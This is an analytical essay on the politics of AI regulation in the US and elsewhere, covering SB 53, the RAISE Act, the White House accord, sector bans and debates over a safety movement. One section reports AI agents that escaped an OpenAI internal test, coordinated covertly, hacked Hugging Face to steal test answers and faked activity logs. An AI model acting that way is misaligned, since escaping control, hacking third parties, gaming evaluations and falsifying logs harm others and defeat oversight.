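Left-right alliances against AI seem unlikely in most other democracies, at least over jobs. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They found 19,411 that used words related to AI and automation, then used an AI model to pick out the 5,317 about work. The model recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and what they wanted governments to do. The researchers did not give it the speaker's party family.

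| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Favoured response |
|---|---|---|
| **Radical left** | Mostly a threat | Regulation and restriction |
| **Greens** | More often a threat | Evenly split between restriction and investment |
| **Social democrats** | Threat and opportunity about equally | Investment and adoption, on balance |
| **Liberals, conservatives and Christian democrats** | Mostly an opportunity | Investment and adoption |
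| **Radical right** | Mostly an opportunity | Investment and adoption |

About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to work. The radical right sounded much like mainstream conservatives, even though earlier research had linked support for radical-right parties to the risk of losing a job to automation. Chueri and Törnberg think these parties find it easier to talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind than about workers' rights.

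Across all parties, 55% of the responses speakers proposed were investment and adoption, 22% were regulation or restriction, 21% were training, and only 2% were compensation for people who lose out. Parties in government were more favourable to AI than parties in opposition, after the researchers allowed for party family, country and year. A populist party that attacks AI in opposition might therefore soften its position once it has to deliver economic growth, though the study did not follow parties as they entered office.

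The model's selection of relevant speeches matched a human coder's in 98% of 538 cases, and in 86% of 190 cases chosen to be difficult. The larger weakness is the small number of speeches. About 4,500 came from the seven party families, or roughly 20 per family in each country if every country had all seven. That is enough to compare families across the whole sample, but not to conclude much about a single party. Speeches also show what politicians want to say in public, which may differ from how they vote.

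The study would have missed most of the American alliance in any case. It covers only the lower chamber of two-chamber parliaments, so it includes nothing that Sanders, Hawley or Blackburn said in the Senate, and Bannon holds no seat. It also covers only speeches that connect AI with work, while much of the American right's opposition concerns children, farmland and states' powers. Austria's nationalists had joined the Greens against genetically modified crops out of a similar concern for farming and resentment of outside control. A radical-right party that welcomes AI in a debate about productivity might still oppose a foreign company's data center in a farming district.

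## AI laws passed so far: safety rules and bans on particular uses

Congress has left most AI regulation to the states, and their laws vary greatly in strength. California and New York require developers of the most capable models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, but neither law lets officials block a model's release. The measures that do block activities have narrower targets, such as AI therapy, driverless taxis and data centers.

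### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the act covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

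These large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. When a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

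A developer can do all this without delaying a release, because it chooses its own safety plan and may publish the risk summary when it releases the model. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company classed as large.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach. It argues that AI changes too fast for legislators to know which rules will work, so the law should first make companies produce the evidence needed to write better rules. That is reasonable if the state can check what companies tell it, but legislators removed the independent audits that an earlier draft of the law would have required starting in 2030. The report also says California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

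### Who got SB 53 passed

SB 53 passed more because of experts and organised groups than because of mass pressure. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. He then convened a group of experts. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, based SB 53 on their recommendations, as he explained in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025).

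The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), names three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors. Unions, parents' groups, AI safety organisations and Anthropic supported the bill, while business and technology associations opposed it or demanded changes. According to the analysis, legislators made concessions to opponents by cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and limiting some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

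Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict this result. Most Americans want more regulation of AI, so legislators could pass a law fairly safely. Hardly any voters would have noticed a change in the revenue threshold, but the companies did, and they got much of what they asked for.

### The first big test of SB 53

In summer 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an internal test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and about 700 joined the attack. Some faked parts of their activity logs.

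OpenAI did not have to report any of this under SB 53. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Most of the law's incident categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers models that deceive their developer, but it excludes tests designed to provoke deception and requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The official's reading is open to argument, since OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception. Still, SB 53 has a serious gap if it does not require developers to report agents breaking out of a laboratory.

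The public learned the details because OpenAI disclosed the hack and allowed outsiders to investigate. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Wiener thinks SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident. He may be right, though he has an obvious interest in defending the bill.

It is also unclear how well companies are obeying the parts of SB 53 that do apply. At the same hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said nobody knew whether any company was complying. The Midas Project, a watchdog, had accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law when it released a coding model. Fortune (2026) quotes the group's founder calling this "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

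The Hugging Face hack changed the politics more than the law had. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It may have acted partly out of self-interest, since stricter rules would also bind its competitors. On 16 November the state's attorney general sued the company, accusing it of making agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). A safety group had already sued under California's computer-access law (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Lawsuits like these could influence developers more than a disclosure rule with small fines.

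### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law.

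The final act takes effect in January 2027 and covers developers similar in size to those SB 53 classes as large. They must publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. This office may matter more than the fines if it hires people who can evaluate AI models.

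Hochul's changes removed the one provision that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. As in California, the industry got a milder bill than the demanding one specialists had written. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter has explained that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

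The accord brings back the outside audits that California's legislators dropped. But companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the auditors will start without knowing which standards to apply. The accord's deadlines are also not legally binding.

Trump announced the accord about two months after the Hugging Face hack and five weeks before the midterms. Both may have encouraged him to show that he was acting on AI safety, but the timing alone can't prove it.

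### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy. Companies may not offer it, and licensed therapists may not let AI make treatment decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. Therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with the client's consent, taking notes. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

Under the Illinois law, a company can't win approval by proving that its product works, however strong the evidence. In a trial published by Dartmouth researchers in March 2025, people with depression who used a purpose-built therapy chatbot reported an average 51% reduction in symptoms. The trial was small, the comparison group received no treatment while it waited, and staff monitored the chatbot's messages, so the result doesn't show that such products are safe to sell.

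The ban quickly led at least one therapy app, Ash, to block users in Illinois. General chatbots such as ChatGPT remained available, and many people confide in them. The law may therefore have removed some products designed for therapy while leaving people with ones that were not. No study has yet shown whether residents are better or worse off.

The state's association of social workers supported the ban. Its members know more than most people about the dangers of bad therapy, but they could also lose clients to a cheap chatbot. This makes it hard to tell how much of the ban is about safety.

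### Companion chatbots for minors

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Their operators must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

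Parents did much to put this subject on the agenda, including Megan Garcia, the Florida mother who had sued over her son's suicide. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said it might amount to a total ban. Common Sense Media, which backed the stricter bill, had withdrawn its support for SB 243 after legislators weakened it.

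Operators don't have to file annual reports on suicide prevention until July 2027, so there is little evidence of the law's effect. The clearest change came in November 2025, before the law took effect, when Character.AI, the company Garcia had sued, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company faced several lawsuits and a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors, which probably worried it more than the law's requirement for a reminder every three hours.

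### Driverless taxis in New York

A New York State traffic law effectively bans driverless taxis by requiring drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, a rule that predates the technology by decades. An ordinary driver who breaks it faces a fine, but a taxi company can't run a business that breaks the law on every trip. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial driverless taxis outside New York City. She dropped the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature. Taxi drivers and transport unions had campaigned against it.

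Here, pressure preserved an old rule instead of creating a new one. The safety argument for keeping it looks weak. Researchers at Waymo, the largest American operator, found that over 56.7 million miles its driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Waymo has an interest in the result, and the percentage is uncertain because serious crashes are rare. But if the true reduction is even half as large, keeping the cars out saves some jobs but also leads to some additional injuries.

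### Four questions about each measure

To separate safety regulation from blunt bans, it helps to ask which risk a measure addresses, whether a developer can meet its conditions and proceed, whether it expires, and whether it slows the building, release or use of AI. The table also includes New York's pause on permits for large data centers.

| Measure | Risk addressed | Can a developer comply and proceed? | Does it expire? | What it slows |
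|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Catastrophic harm from the most capable models | Yes | No | Release, barely |
| **RAISE Act** | Catastrophic harm from the most capable models | Yes | No | Release, barely |
| **White House accord** | Poor safety controls inside AI companies | Yes | Companies can withdraw | Probably nothing |
| **Illinois therapy ban** | Harmful treatment | No, except as an aid to a therapist | No | Use |
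| **SB 243** | Self-harm and sexual content | Yes | No | Use, slightly |
| **New York's hand-on-the-wheel law** | Crashes | Only with a human driver | No | Use |
| **New York's data center pause** | Strain on power, water and the environment | Not during the pause | Within a year, unless renewed | Building |

The rules aimed at the worst dangers slow AI the least, partly because the people who wrote them wanted companies to accept them. Another reason is that a disclosure rule gives opponents no way to block a product or project, whereas a missing permit stops a data center and a licensing rule stops a therapy app.

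A safety rule can be useful without slowing deployment. A company that finds a flaw while preparing its risk summary can fix it before release, and the public may never hear of it. But nobody has yet shown that SB 53 has had this effect. The seven measures are examples rather than a representative sample, since states have enacted more than a hundred AI laws.

### Can a mass movement win stronger rules?

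AI safety advocates have mostly worked through researchers, officials and company staff. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) notes that the results have been fragile. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, and the European Union moved to dilute and delay its AI Act.

Some organisers conclude that experts need voters behind them. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that safety advocates cannot match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with larger groups. He expects concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers to draw crowds. A March 2026 protest in San Francisco focused on the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and attracted a couple of hundred people at most.

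The best evidence for McCoy's view is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against overriding state AI laws. Expert testimony alone would probably not have moved so many Republicans. Without that vote, SB 53 might never have taken effect. However, the vote only blocked a bill, and the same groups split over preemption when Congress later considered safety rules.

A movement could also leave the details to experts and pressure politicians to act, but its members may not care about the same dangers. Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI. But the AP-NORC survey found that about eight in ten Americans think it very important to keep AI under human control. People apparently don't need to believe AI will cause extinction to want rules against losing control of it, so organisers have more support to build on than the first poll suggests.

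### The risk of crude demands

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues against building such a movement. He accepts that popular support helped to win the Senate vote, but worries that movements rally around fixed demands, while good safety policy has to change as the technology does. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would be useless today. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and change their demands when the number stops falling, but nobody can measure whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is falling.

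Leicht therefore expects more popular causes to take over the movement. A politician who wants credit for acting on AI could then satisfy the movement with a measure that does nothing for safety. The fights over data centers fit this prediction well. Hundreds of local governments have restricted data centers, and hardly any of those restrictions mention what AI models can do.

He also fears that a movement organised by wealthy donors would make real public concern look fake, and that its most extreme members would discredit the experts. There is some support for the second fear. The man arrested for the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home had reportedly posted 34 messages in the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. PauseAI condemned the attack, but opponents can still use the connection to discredit cautious researchers who have never heard of the forum.

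Leicht's claim that movements can't change their demands is a weaker part of his argument. His example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, whose supporters he thinks could not easily have moved to another issue. Yet many later regrouped around immigration under the same leader, Nigel Farage, whose party led national polls in 2025. Expert-made laws can also become outdated. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a fixed number, although a state agency must recommend changes to it every year.

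Part of the dispute is now moot because a large backlash already exists, most of which safety advocates did not build. They can still choose which parts of it to join. Leicht recommends narrow groups with a clear constituency, such as young people or artists, because they would be harder for another cause to capture. The parents behind the chatbot laws are a good example, but they also show the limits of his approach, because their laws don't address models that help someone make a weapon.

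### Is "ban it" easier to sell?

The blog *Artificial Debates* predicts that an ambitious politician will organise the anger about AI around a ban. A ban is easier to put in a slogan than a testing regime. In a British survey it cites, two groups who dislike AI and need little persuading made up 45% of the population, and even the friendliest group was split between excitement and concern. The blog also notes that the United States banned alcohol for 13 years, although many people liked it.

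Local votes support the prediction. Most of the data center restrictions that voters approved in November 2026 were full or partial bans. But those voters mostly faced a yes-or-no question about a building that offered them few benefits, while a ban on chatbots would take away something that half of American adults use.

State politicians have been more cautious. Newsom vetoed the strict chatbot bill because it might amount to a ban, and Maine's governor vetoed a statewide data center moratorium. Among the midterm winners that Data Center Watch analysed, those who preferred regulation or conditions outnumbered supporters of a ban or moratorium by almost four to one. Campaigners for Prohibition had to organise for decades before it passed. Calls for a ban seem to succeed where the target is local or a profession wants protection, and to struggle where many voters would miss the product.

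### Can early rules prevent bans?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *The Coming AI Backlash* (2026) that the federal government can't keep regulating AI as little as it does now, but that a drastic pause wouldn't last either. The longer Congress waits, he writes, the more likely it is to respond to a crisis with hasty rules that protect people poorly and still damage the industry. He wants the government to test advanced models for safety before companies deploy them, and to share the economic gains more widely.

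The best support for this view is polling by the AI Policy Institute, in which the majority for a temporary ban disappeared when voters could choose mandatory safety standards instead. But milder laws can also halt a technology, as happened in California, where a law that legislators passed in 1976 as a milder alternative to a ballot measure stopped new nuclear plants for half a century.

Early rules also have to address what people are angry about. SB 53 was in force throughout 2026, yet local governments adopted more than 500 data center restrictions in the first ten months of that year. This doesn't refute McGuire, because a law about catastrophic risk would not have calmed people worried about their water, but it means that a safety law can forestall a ban on models much more easily than a ban on data centers.

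The rules must also work when something goes wrong. If a state promises to monitor dangerous models and then learns about a hack from the company that caused it, voters have less reason to trust the next promise. Weak early rules could therefore make a later ban more likely.

### When a halt would make AI safer

A halt lowers risk if people use the extra time to make AI safer. McGuire cites estimates that the capabilities of leading models double about every four months. At that rate, a law that takes a year to write will apply to models about eight times as capable as those that existed when drafting began. A halt would let legislators and safety researchers catch up. According to Mission Local, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development.

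The restrictions adopted so far provide very little extra time. If opposition removes 2% to 10% of the data center capacity added in a year, the loss equals about one to five weeks of construction. New York's pause gives its regulators time to write standards, but only for power, water and the environment.

A halt can also move AI development to places with weaker oversight. Wiener wants to slow the leading companies but does not call for a full pause, partly because anyone can already download capable models, many of them from overseas. Senators at the hearing that Liu covered disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead. How serious this problem is depends on where the work would go. A company that moves a data center from New York to Texas is still subject to the same federal law and probably to SB 53. If the best research moved to a foreign company that published nothing,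 American regulators would lose access to most of what they can now learn.

Companies may also keep working during a halt that covers only release. The agents that hacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test, so a ban on releasing new models would not have stopped them. Leicht similarly warns that keeping advanced models inside companies can look like a victory for safety but be counterproductive.

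A halt on training large models would avoid that problem but create another if chips kept improving. If the computing power a dollar buys grew by 40% a year, the same budget would buy almost twice as much after a two-year halt. Companies could then make one big jump instead of two smaller ones that researchers had time to study. Governments could limit the jump by lifting the halt in stages, with tests at each stage.

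The greatest harm from a badly aimed halt may be political, because legislators who have just voted to stop data centers can tell angry voters that they have acted on AI, and may feel less need to pass an unglamorous bill on audits. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez have tried to avoid this by tying the end of their proposed moratorium to new safeguards, which would give companies a reason to want a safety law. If Congress then failed to agree on one, the moratorium would become an open-ended ban on construction, and companies could keep training models in the data centers they already have.
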